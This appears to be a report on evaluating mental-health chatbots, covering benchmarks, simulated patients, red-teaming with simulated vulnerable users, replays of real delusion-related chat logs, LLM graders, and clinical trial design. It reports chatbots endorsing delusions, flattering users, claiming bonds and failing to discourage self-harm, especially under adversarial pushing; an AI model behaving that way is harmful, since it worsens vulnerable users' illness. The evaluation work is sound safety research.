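### Fixed test questions

A benchmark is a set of test items with an agreed way of scoring the answers. For a mental health chatbot, an item might be the message "I've stopped eating and I feel great", with a list of what a good reply must include and avoid. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of language models in mental health, describes safety as the baseline to establish before assessing therapy. Some of the benchmarks it covers test whether a model withholds harmful content and offers crisis resources. Others test whether the model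 uses techniques such as Socratic questioning correctly or only gives generic advice.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, produced potentially harmful content 6.2 per cent of the time. Six general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, did so between 18.0 and 52.0 per cent of the time. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The overall rate combines the three subjects, so it doesn't show how Ash handles eating disorders in particular. A chatbot can also lower its rate by refusing to answer.

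For the most dangerous items, a maker could set the pass mark at no failures, but a product that passes may still fail occasionally. If a product fails at a rate p, the chance of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 clean replies therefore rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, and it takes about 30,000 to rule out one above 1 in 10,000. Woebot Health's 2,207 clean replies are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 740, and that limit applies only to users and exercises like those in its trial.

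Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorized answers. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises this problem, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions. The FDA also warns about test sets that don't represent real users, and about saturation, which occurs when so many models score near the top of a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes them.

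### Simulated patients over many turns

To test a whole conversation, a developer writes a patient's history, symptoms and way of speaking, and decides what the patient will reveal and when. A language model then plays the patient, and a grader scores the transcript.

The broadest recent comparison is *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 language models in conversations of up to 20 turns with 200 simulated patients. The models were tested under different instructions and settings, for a total of 125 configurations. The patients' problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes several at once, and 40 patients had no active risk. A grader scored 47 items.

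GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, with 98.96 out of 100. Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk, with 96.11, while the weakest configuration scored 52.39. On suicide alone, the older GPT-5.2 led with 96.4. Nearly every configuration recognised danger, and the average score for clinical judgement was 99.8. They differed much more in how well they explored the danger, for example by asking about triggers, immediate safety and sources of support. Scores for this averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A chatbot that answers "I can't see the point any more" with sympathy and a helpline number may never find out whether the user has a plan.

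Instructions to act as a supportive listener had unpredictable effects, raising the risk score in 24 of 61 matched comparisons and lowering it in 37. One small IBM model's score rose by almost 18 points, while an Nvidia model's fell by 6. More reasoning time did not help on average either. A maker that adds its own instructions to a model therefore can't use the model's published score for the finished product.

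Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real voice conversations with a chatbot called Amanda and found substantial overlap in the language. But the Amanda studies had excluded people at risk, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated suicidal patients talk to a chatbot as suicidal people do, although they draw on accounts from people with lived experience. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study that built simulated users from Reddit posts, warns that instructions can leave artefacts in the dialogue, that profiles simplify people, and that two language models can reinforce each other.

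The scoring is also generous because, if a conversation ended before the chatbot reached safety planning, the grader left those items out instead of marking them as failures. An average can also hide complete failures. A product that scored 100 with 192 patients and zero with the other eight would still average 96. A better pass mark would set a minimum score for every conversation that involves imminent danger and use the average only for the rest.

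### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, the tester tries to make the product fail. Human testers can improvise, but they are slow and tend to reuse the same tricks, so researchers increasingly use language models instead.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky plan or confirmation of a belief. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each chatbot, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another language model rated, from 1 to 10, how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

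The chatbots behaved worst with simulated psychosis and mania, and best with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores also rose over the conversation, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The team's explanation is that ordinary supportiveness can make the illness worse. A chatbot's enthusiasm for a new business plan is usually harmless, but it may be harmful if the user has barely slept for days and is about to spend their savings.

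The nine models tested are now outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with a score of 1.02, close to the minimum, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except in the Grok family. This is some progress since *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which reported that all the models it tested tended to perpetuate delusions in scenarios of 12 steps.

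In one of the study's experiments, the team found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's behaviour stayed less concerning for at least the next five turns. Guardrails that catch an early mistake may therefore prevent several later ones.

Like the virtual patients of Cheng and colleagues, these simulated users were told to push the system, so the scores don't show how often it would fail with ordinary users. A good result is less convincing if the attacks were weak. A maker should decide in advance how many profiles, turns and attempts to use and how many failures of each severity to accept. After fixing a failure, the maker should test with new attacks, because the repair may work only against the old ones.

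### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, instead of simulated patients. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation, gave newer models the real text up to each user message, and had a language model check the next reply for 16 behaviours.

GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6 per cent of replies, compared with 86.2 per cent of the original chatbots' replies. That comparison exaggerates the progress because the team had selected conversations in which the original replies were harmful. A fairer baseline is the 50.3 per cent rate the team found when it reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies. Progress also varied between companies, and the rate for Grok 4.20 was about 70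 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 showed behaviours such as expressing affection or claiming a bond more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0 against 13.6 per cent).

A pass mark needs separate limits for harmful things the product does and protective things it fails to do, because a product can do well on one and badly on the other. The small model Qwen3.5-9B flattered users least and rarely supported delusions, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0 per cent of the replies checked for this, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

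Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation also raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Even a 20-turn simulation would be far too short to reveal this increase.

In a replay test, the user's next message always responds to the old chatbot, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the person down. The sample also had only 18 people, so the results may not represent delusions in general, let alone other disorders. Neither K-Bench nor the adversarial study by Weilnhammer and colleagues included eating disorders as a category. A maker whose users may have one would have to write its own tests, and the Tessa transcripts are an obvious place to start.

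### Clinicians and language models as graders

Someone has to judge whether a chatbot's replies are good, and clinicians don't always agree. In K-Bench, six clinicians read 151 transcripts, with at least three rating each transcript independently. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the items about the chatbot's conduct, but in only 65.7 per cent of comparisons when they rated the severity of a patient's suicide risk. Most disagreements about risk were between neighbouring levels such as "high" and "imminent", but the difference between those two often determines whether to arrange a follow-up or call an ambulance. Twenty-seven clinicians rated replies for Weilnhammer and colleagues, and the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect.

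High agreement can also mislead when almost every answer is the same. If two raters each tick "yes" at random on 95 per cent of items, they will agree on about 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent, of them. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A maker that publishes clinicians' ratings should report kappa or a similar statistic, and explain how it resolved disagreements. A cautious rule would fail any transcript that at least two of three clinicians independently call unsafe, and send any that only one flags to another reader.

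Having clinicians read tens of thousands of replies is too expensive, so most of these studies use a language model as the grader. K-Bench's grader, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 per cent of items, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 89.4 per cent. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the model applied the rules more consistently than individual clinicians did, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The consensus was built from the clinicians' most common answer to each item, and two of the researchers reviewed ties and discrepancies, so it leaves out many individual mistakes. Almost any competent rater would match that consensus more often than they would match another clinician. The grader in DelusionEval reached 77.9 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.566, which is enough to compare models roughly but too low to certify one.

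A more serious problem is that a grader may miss the same faults as the model it grades. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude models to play the users and grade the replies, and a Claude model ranked first. When they repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, its score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still better than the other chatbots' original scores, but the team didn't retest those chatbots, so we don't know how they would have ranked with GPT-5. Graders from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. This rules out some quirks specific to one company's models, but both graders could still give a good score to the same warm, unhelpful reply.

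Clinicians can catch the grader's mistakes by re-reading a random sample of transcripts without seeing its scores. The sample should include many replies that the grader passed, because its most dangerous mistakes will be among them.

### A worked test for suicide risk

A maker can test how well its chatbot recognises users at risk of suicide by measuring sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk users the chatbot flags, and specificity is the share of other users it does not flag. At-risk users it misses are false negatives, and other users it flags are false positives.

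Assume, purely for illustration, that the product has 10,000 users in a week and that 2 per cent of them, or 200, express some suicidal risk. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent:

- the product flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20
- it also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800 users, which is 490 people
- of its 670 alerts, 180 are right, or 27 per cent.

The maker can usually adjust how readily the product raises an alert. The other two rows show plausible results of doing so.

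| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 85% | 4 | 1,470 | 12% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Sparing | 80% | 99% | 40 | 98 | 62% |

No row is correct for every product. If an alert only displays a helpline number, 1,470 false alarms may be tolerable, though users may stop reading the message if they see it too often. If a staff member spends ten minutes on each alert, even the middle setting would take about 112 hours of staff time a week.

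The share of alerts that are right depends as much on how many users are at risk as on the product's accuracy. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, only 15 of the 10,000 would be at risk. The middle setting would still raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 3 per cent of its alerts would be right. In a test with K-Bench's mix of 160 patients at risk and 40 without risk, the same product would raise 144 correct alerts and two false ones, so 99 per cent would be right. A buyer shown the 99 per cent figure should ask what share of the test cases were at risk.

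The test also has to be large enough. If a product flags 90 of 100 at-risk test cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 94 per cent, so it might miss between 11 and 35 of the 200 real users. These figures are per user, but many products check every message. If false alarms occur independently, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even when the check correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless messages.

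These tests concern risk that a user expresses in the conversation. They don't predict who will later attempt suicide, which clinicians can't do reliably either. Vowels and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians' unaided predictions miss many people who later attempt suicide, and that most people clinicians identify as likely to make an attempt don't make one.

### The FDA's competency approach

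The FDA's discussion paper would organise tests like these into an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners can't test a trainee on every case they might meet, so they test a range of abilities and then watch the trainee practise. The agency calls the tests without patients "device benchmarking" and proposes ten elements for it. A maker would choose among them according to the product's purpose and risk. The table follows Innolitics' account, and the last column applies each element to a chatbot for depression.

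| Element | What the FDA would examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the product escalates, and whether it does so too little or too much | A user hints at a plan over six messages |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and drift, without refusing too much | A user begs it to act as their doctor |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence | A user asks whether therapy will cure them |
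| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines and groups with special needs | Advice for a user who is pregnant |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions and hasty conclusions | Asking about sleep and alcohol before blaming work |
| Handling numbers | Doses, units and impossible values | Adding up a PHQ-9 correctly |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy and pressure on the user | Explaining an exercise to a poor reader |
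| Reliability | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | The same message sent 50 times |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects and literacy | Slang for self-harm |
| Acting on its own | Planning, errors in other software and human approval | Booking an appointment |

The K-Bench results on instructions support the FDA's idea of testing the finished product rather than the language model alone. But K-Bench and the adversarial study both tested the models through developers' interfaces, without a consumer app's guardrails and memory, so neither could replace a maker's own tests.

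The maker would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The graders, including any language model used as a grader, would be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The agency is also considering whether outside organisations could run the benchmarks and manage the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This would help keep questions out of training data. K-Bench already withholds its patients and transcripts for that reason, so outsiders can't check whether its items are good.

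Benchmarking would lead to "clinical confirmation", for which the FDA lists five methods in order of rigour and exposure to patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the product responds to records of real patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which it runs alongside real care but nobody acts on what it produces.
3. Standardised patients, in which trained actors use it.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge its output in real cases.
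5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Old records, replay and shadow deployment are poor ways to test a chatbot because the patient never answers its new reply. Actors can respond to the chatbot, so they offer the earliest realistic test of a whole conversation with a person, although they can't show whether patients would get better or worse. For replies with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It doesn't say how many cases the comparison would need.

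The FDA would allow some products to skip the prospective study. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that explains what panic attacks are. But the first four methods can't show that a treatment reduces depression, because they don't follow patients to see whether their symptoms improve.

Innolitics cites UpDoc as a precedent for a narrow language-model product. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 for use under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, much like a hybrid tool. If that is right, UpDoc is an exception to MedTech Dive's later report that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

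### Licensing AI like a clinician

Several articles in medical journals go further and propose licensing AI systems roughly as states license doctors and nurses. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) observe that the FDA has mostly cleared AI tools for narrow, well-defined tasks. Generative products can do many things. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, adds that one company may build the model, another may adapt it and others may extend it, with no clear line of accountability. Bressman and colleagues propose treating a generative product like a nurse practitioner or other advanced practitioner, with the level of supervision depending on the task.

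Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a more detailed scheme in *JAMA* in April 2026, which Bergman explained to Penn LDI. An AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist exam. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, like a doctor in residency, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a renewable one- or two-year licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting. A new federal office would run the system.

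Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, describes a similar proposal by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. They argue that no regulator could examine every possible interaction before approval, and that a single assessment could not show how a product behaves afterwards. The argument is sound, though Google sells the kind of model that would benefit from a workable route to approval.

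The case for licensing therapy chatbots is strongest on supervised practice and limited scope, which would suit them well. Exams are the weakest part of the case. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's now outdated o1-preview scored 96 per cent on questions derived from the medical licensing exam, so a pass mark at the human median would exclude few current models. An exam works for people partly because anyone who passes it also has years of training and a lifetime of dealing with others. A model can pass without the skills that come from that experience. Language models that could define prolonged exposure still made the mistake of telling patients in the middle of an exercise that they were safe.

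Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal by Bressman and colleagues a clever thought experiment, but ask who would be liable for an AI system's errors. In their editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, published with the proposal, they also doubt that medical boards have the expertise to judge software, and expect that some central regulation would still be needed to assess a model's potential for harm before release. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, raised a problem with supervision, telling Craven that clinicians are already stretched and can't realistically audit every output.

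In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies to keep AI under doctors' oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), which was put to the association, called for model legislation to prevent independent licences for AI "providers". Doctors have a professional interest in preventing such licences, as well as a concern for patients.

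How much evidence a licence requires also depends on the law that creates it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a state bill that would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI without human supervision. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would first receive a two-year provisional licence, then a full one once its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state did not decide on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company would receive it automatically, based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

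## Designing a trial that can detect benefit and harm

Simulated patients can't recover, so a maker that claims its chatbot treats depression eventually has to test it with people who are depressed. The most detailed public advice on such trials comes from the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The advice doesn't bind the FDA and includes no sample sizes or pass marks. But the committee discussed one hypothetical product at length, and its answers raise most of the choices that trial designers face.

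### The committee's prescription chatbot

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the product as a language model that imitates conversation with a human therapist. Doctors would prescribe it as a stand-alone treatment for adults aged 22 or over who have major depressive disorder and are not in therapy. The patient in the scenario has a diagnosis, is sometimes tearful because of growing stress, and has repeatedly turned down therapy but is willing to try software at home.

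The committee expected such a product to give people earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. It wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, because substance use or a metabolic condition can look like depression. It also wanted the clinician and patient to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists the evidence the committee wanted before release, including a stronger comparison than a waitlist, few exclusions, outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, the rate at which the product misses safety events, and a stepwise evaluation that begins under clinicians' oversight. The 24-hour summary is milder about waitlists, describing them as something that "may not be ideal". Each request is sensible, but they are hard to satisfy together. Few exclusions expose more vulnerable people to an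 unproven product, and close oversight means the trial tests the overseers as well as the product.

### Who takes part

A trial of this chatbot should confirm each participant's diagnosis by interview, not by questionnaire alone. It should also recruit through the doctors who would prescribe the chatbot, because few people who answer an advertisement for AI therapy will resemble patients who keep refusing therapy.

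Deciding whom to exclude is harder. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed studies of 21 generative tools and found five that had excluded people because of suicidal thoughts. The Therabot trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. That is a reasonable precaution with a new product, but suicidal thoughts are a symptom of major depression, so doctors who prescribed the chatbot would soon be giving it to the kinds of patients the trial had excluded.

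A trial could follow the committee's stepwise approach. A small first stage could exclude people at high risk and have clinicians read every message. If that stage met criteria fixed beforehand, a later one could admit people with suicidal thoughts but no plan, and people with several disorders. Patricia Areán told the committee that people with several disorders belong in later-stage trials because they are typical of real patients. By the last stage, participants should get only as much human oversight as the product's buyers will get.

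### What each comparison group can show

Most studies of self-guided mental health apps still use only a passive control, such as a waitlist. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* counted 64 such studies (58 per cent) and 38 (35 per cent) that used only an active control.

A waitlist may even make the product look better than it is. The protocol for a Norwegian trial, *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps*, uses a placebo app instead because people put on a waitlist may feel worse when they expect no help (a nocebo effect). The protocol adds that an app's capacity isn't limited, so participants would see no good reason to wait.

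Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, argue that a good control should match the product in structure, attention, credibility and the expectation of getting better. They cite research in which control groups received online material such as collections of popular self-help content. Participants found this material about as credible as purpose-built digital programmes, and outcomes differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations. If that holds for chatbots, much of the benefit seen in waitlist trials may come from having something plausible to do.

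A sham chatbot would be the control closest to the product. The FDA suggests making the sham as easy to use as the product, checking that people spend similar time on both, and having outsiders test the blinding before the main trial. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of an MIT and OpenAI trial, objects that the trial's reference group could talk about anything, and suggests that a group limited to impersonal topics would have been a better placebo. That limit is hard to keep with a generative sham. If a participant mentions a terrible day, a sympathetic reply is already part of the treatment, and refusing to discuss it may reveal the sham.

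| Comparison group | Question the trial answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a waitlist | Do people do better with the product than with no help? | Whether the therapy helped, or only attention and hope |
| Sham chatbot | Does the therapy add anything to a conversation? | Whether the product matches existing treatments |
| Scripted tool | Can generated text replace scripted text? | Whether either works, if the scripted tool is itself poorly tested |
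| General chatbot | Does the product do more than one people can already use free of charge? | Whether either is better than nothing |
| Therapist | Can the product stand in for a therapist? | Whether it helps people who would never see one |

The committee's patient refuses therapy, so comparing the chatbot with a therapist would be irrelevant to that patient. The alternative is the doctor's ordinary care, perhaps with medication. A trial could therefore give everyone ordinary care and add the chatbot for one group and a sham for the other. For a clinic that already runs a scripted programme, the trial should compare the chatbot with that programme, as Olisaeloka and colleagues also recommend.

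General chatbots complicate every design, because participants in any group can use one. In the ChatMind trial, Kuta and colleagues asked the untreated group not to use chatbots for psychological help, but some participants may have done so anyway. The ChatGPT group's treatment also varied, since the free app moved users to a smaller model once they reached their message limit. Researchers should ask all participants what else they used, because if the control group uses ChatGPT, the tested product will look less effective.

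Evidence comparing digital tools with therapists is limited. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of the scripted Woebot were non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group, though the review gives no effect size. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* tested a digital programme for non-inferiority against records of similar NHS patients, without randomisation. Matching on records can balance starting scores but not people's motives for choosing a digital programme.

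A buyer also can't learn how much the choice of control matters by comparing separate trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect on depression of 0.53 in five studies that used a self-help book as the control, but only 0.19 in three that used a waitlist. Differences in the studies' participants, length or quality probably explain the gap, since the controls alone could explain it only if reading a self-help book were worse than waiting.

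### How many people a non-inferiority trial needs

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a generative tool can replace its scripted one. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here δ is the non-inferiority margin in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives a new tool that is exactly as good as the old one an 80 per cent chance of passing. With a margin of 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 participants per group, or 393 with unrounded constants. If a quarter of participants drop out, the trial has to enrol 524 per group.

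| Margin (standard deviations) | PHQ-9 points, if the standard deviation is 5 | People per group | With 25% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,570 | 2,094 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 393 | 524 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 175 | 234 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 63 | 84 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of participants needed, so a maker has a strong incentive to choose a wide one. But scripted chatbots beat their controls by only about 0.27 standard deviations on depression, and Birk and colleagues cite 0.26 to 0.28 from 176 trials of mental health apps. With a margin of 0.3, a product that does nothing could pass. Even a margin of 0.2 allows the new tool to lose about three-quarters of the old one's benefit. To ensure that the new tool keeps at least half of that benefit, the margin must be about 0.135, which requires 862 people per group.

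The benefit is also uncertain. If the true benefit is near 0.02, the bottom of its confidence interval, no affordable trial could use a margin small enough to preserve it. A third group that receives a sham or ordinary care is therefore well worth the money, unless strong trials already support the scripted tool. If neither chatbot beats the third group, matching the scripted tool is not a good reason to use the generative one.

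The formula also assumes that the two tools are equally good. If the generative tool is actually 0.05 worse, still well within the margin of 0.2, the trial needs 698 people per group for the same chance of passing.

Careless conduct is a bigger problem in a non-inferiority trial than in a superiority trial, because when participants barely use either tool, their results become similar, and similar results count as success. Besides the usual analysis by assigned group, researchers should therefore separately analyse participants who used the tools as intended, and expect both analyses to agree. The second analysis can mislead on its own. In the ChatMind trial, more people dropped out of the therapy app's group than the other groups, so Kuta and colleagues relied mainly on the analysis by assigned group.

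### What to measure, and for how long

A depression score is the natural main outcome for a depression treatment. The committee also wanted measures of daily functioning and of what patients themselves report, since someone can score three points lower and still be unable to work. The score would be more trustworthy if it came from an interviewer who doesn't know which group the participant is in. The chatbot being tested should not collect it, because participants who have grown fond of the chatbot may give it more favorable answers.

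A trial that uses the PHQ-9 needs someone who will promptly see and act on a worrying answer about suicidal thoughts, because a clinician may not be present when the patient gives it. When a committee member asked whether studies of digital care had placed the questionnaire inside the chatbot, Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, answered that practice varied but that patients usually filled it in alone on a screen.

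To measure missed safety events, staff have to read conversations that the product did not flag. This is feasible in a trial. If 393 people each send 260 messages, the average in the Therabot trial, reading all 102,000 or so messages at ten seconds each takes about 284 hours. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could review every message in routine care, which is a good reason to measure the miss rate during the trial.

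When the FDA judges how long a trial should last, it considers the course of the disorder, the expected length of treatment and the maker's claim. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes a meta-analysis of 18 trials, 11 of which lasted six weeks or less. That may be long enough to see scores fall, but depression often returns after months, and a habit of confiding only in a chatbot may also take months to form. A reasonable trial of the committee's product might measure the main outcome after 12 weeks and follow people for a year. Few ethics boards would let researchers keep depressed people on a waitlist for a year, which is another reason to use an active control.

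The maker of a generative tool may want to update the model during a long trial, which would make the result an average over two products. The maker can freeze the version for the length of the trial, or at least record every change. Birk and colleagues ask researchers to describe the underlying model, the developer's instructions, the guardrails and the interface separately, because a phrase like "we tested ChatGPT" doesn't identify what participants used.

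### Deciding what counts as harm

Chatbot trials often report no harm because nobody defined what would count as harm. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed explained what would count as an adverse event (AE) from a generative chatbot, and only two, those of Woebot and Therabot, formally monitored AEs. Research on older digital tools is only slightly better. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* found that 12 of 37 studies of self-help tools for young people described how they had assessed AEs. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* examined seven studies that reported "no AEs" and found that all seven contained signs of AEs, such as worsening or new symptoms.

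Part of the trouble is that drug trials supplied the standard definition, an "untoward medical occurrence". Psychological treatments mostly do harm in other ways. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* lists worsening symptoms, which affect roughly 3 to 10 per cent of psychotherapy patients, new symptoms, and failure to improve. The last may seem an odd kind of harm, but a treatment that doesn't work can keep someone from one that would. A protocol for the committee's chatbot could cover at least these:

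- **Worsening symptoms.** The protocol sets a threshold in advance, such as a rise of 5 points on the PHQ-9. Some therapists regard a temporary dip as part of treatment, so it should also state how long a rise must last.
- **New symptoms.** Interviewers ask about mania, delusions and disordered eating, which a depression questionnaire does not cover.
- **Dependence.** Researchers report the heaviest users separately, and ask about distress when the chatbot is unavailable and about time spent with other people. Averages hide this harm. Birk and colleagues cite data on more than 6,000 young Americans whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, while a small group spent more than 40 minutes.
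- **Delayed help-seeking.** Researchers ask both groups whether they started, stopped or put off therapy or medication, and check medical records where they can. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned the committee that chatbots could draw people away from proven treatments.
- **Unsafe replies.** Reviewers count them whether or not anyone came to harm, with separate criteria for each condition. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, gives the example of encouraging weight loss in someone with an eating disorder, in his answers for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

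In *Clinical Trails for Generative AI Menal Health Interventions*, her slides for the committee, Areán recommends reporting the number needed to harm, which is how many people have to use the product for one additional person to be harmed. If 8 per cent of chatbot users get worse and 5 per cent of the control group do, the difference is 3 percentage points, so the number is about 33.

A count of harms needs a control group, because bad things happen to people during any trial. McFadyen and colleagues asked Limbic Care users and workbook users to report every health problem, whatever its cause. About 37 per cent of the app's users reported at least one, which would look alarming without the 38 per cent among the workbook's users. *Efficacy and safety of behavioural activation on depression* describes a Peruvian trial in which suicidal thoughts increased in 3.7 per cent of treated patients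 and 7.4 per cent of the comparison group.

Asking participants about harm is not enough. Limbic Care's users reported 190 events, and only one report included a complaint about the app, which was that it hadn't relieved stress at work. People can report a headache or a panic attack, but someone whose chatbot has agreed that colleagues are plotting against them is unlikely to report the conversation as a harm. They might describe it as the first time anyone listened. Staff have to find such cases in transcripts and interviews.

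Once an event is recorded, someone has to judge how serious it was and whether the product caused it. Alison Darcy, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, says that a committee reviewed safety events at Woebot Health. A paid outside physician chaired it, and the other two members were company executives. Staff had to report serious events within 24 hours of learning of them. Darcy adds that the company detected no serious adverse events among the more than 1.5 million people Woebot engaged with. Among so many people, some must have been hospitalized or died while they were users, for whatever reason, so the lack of detected events mainly reflects how little a company hears about its users outside a trial.

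### How rare a harm a trial can rule out

A trial large enough for a non-inferiority test can detect fairly common harms. If 5 per cent of people get worse on the old tool and 10 per cent on the new one, a trial needs about 430 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only 7 per cent get worse on the new tool, the trial needs about 2,200 people per group.

When nobody in a trial experiences a particular harm, the 3/n rule used in testing also gives an upper bound on its true rate. For Woebot Health's 2,207 clean replies, the bound is about 0.14 per cent per reply. But those replies went to only 81 people, so the bound per user is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the product breaks a rule with one user in every 27 over two weeks.

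The figure per user is safer to rely on, because replies to the same person are not independent. The person's problems and writing style stay the same, and the model's earlier replies may affect its later ones. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice only to people who mention fasting. If none of the 81 users mentions it, the advice will never appear, whether they receive 2,000 replies or 200,000. In the trial, for example, three of the four replies that reviewers disliked came from one session with one user, according to *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*.

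Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per user and ρ measures how alike one user's replies are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all good or all bad). Woebot's users received about 27 generated replies each. If ρ were only 0.1, the 2,207 replies would count as about 610 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.14 to about 0.5 per cent. If ρ were 1, they would count as 81. Statisticians can't estimate ρ for rule-breaking from this trial, because no reply broke a rule.

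The same rule gives the number of users a trial needs:

- To exclude a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to use the product without a single case.
- To exclude 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to.
- If one case occurs, the numbers rise to about 4,700 and 47,000.

By comparison, if a trial finds no cases among 393 users, researchers can rule out only rates above about 1 in 130. All these figures are valid only if researchers know what happened to everyone, and people who have been harmed may be the most likely to stop responding. The figures also apply only to events that would not happen without the chatbot, such as a reply that encourages suicide. Suicide attempts happen without chatbots too, so researchers need a comparison group to detect an increase. To detect a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group.

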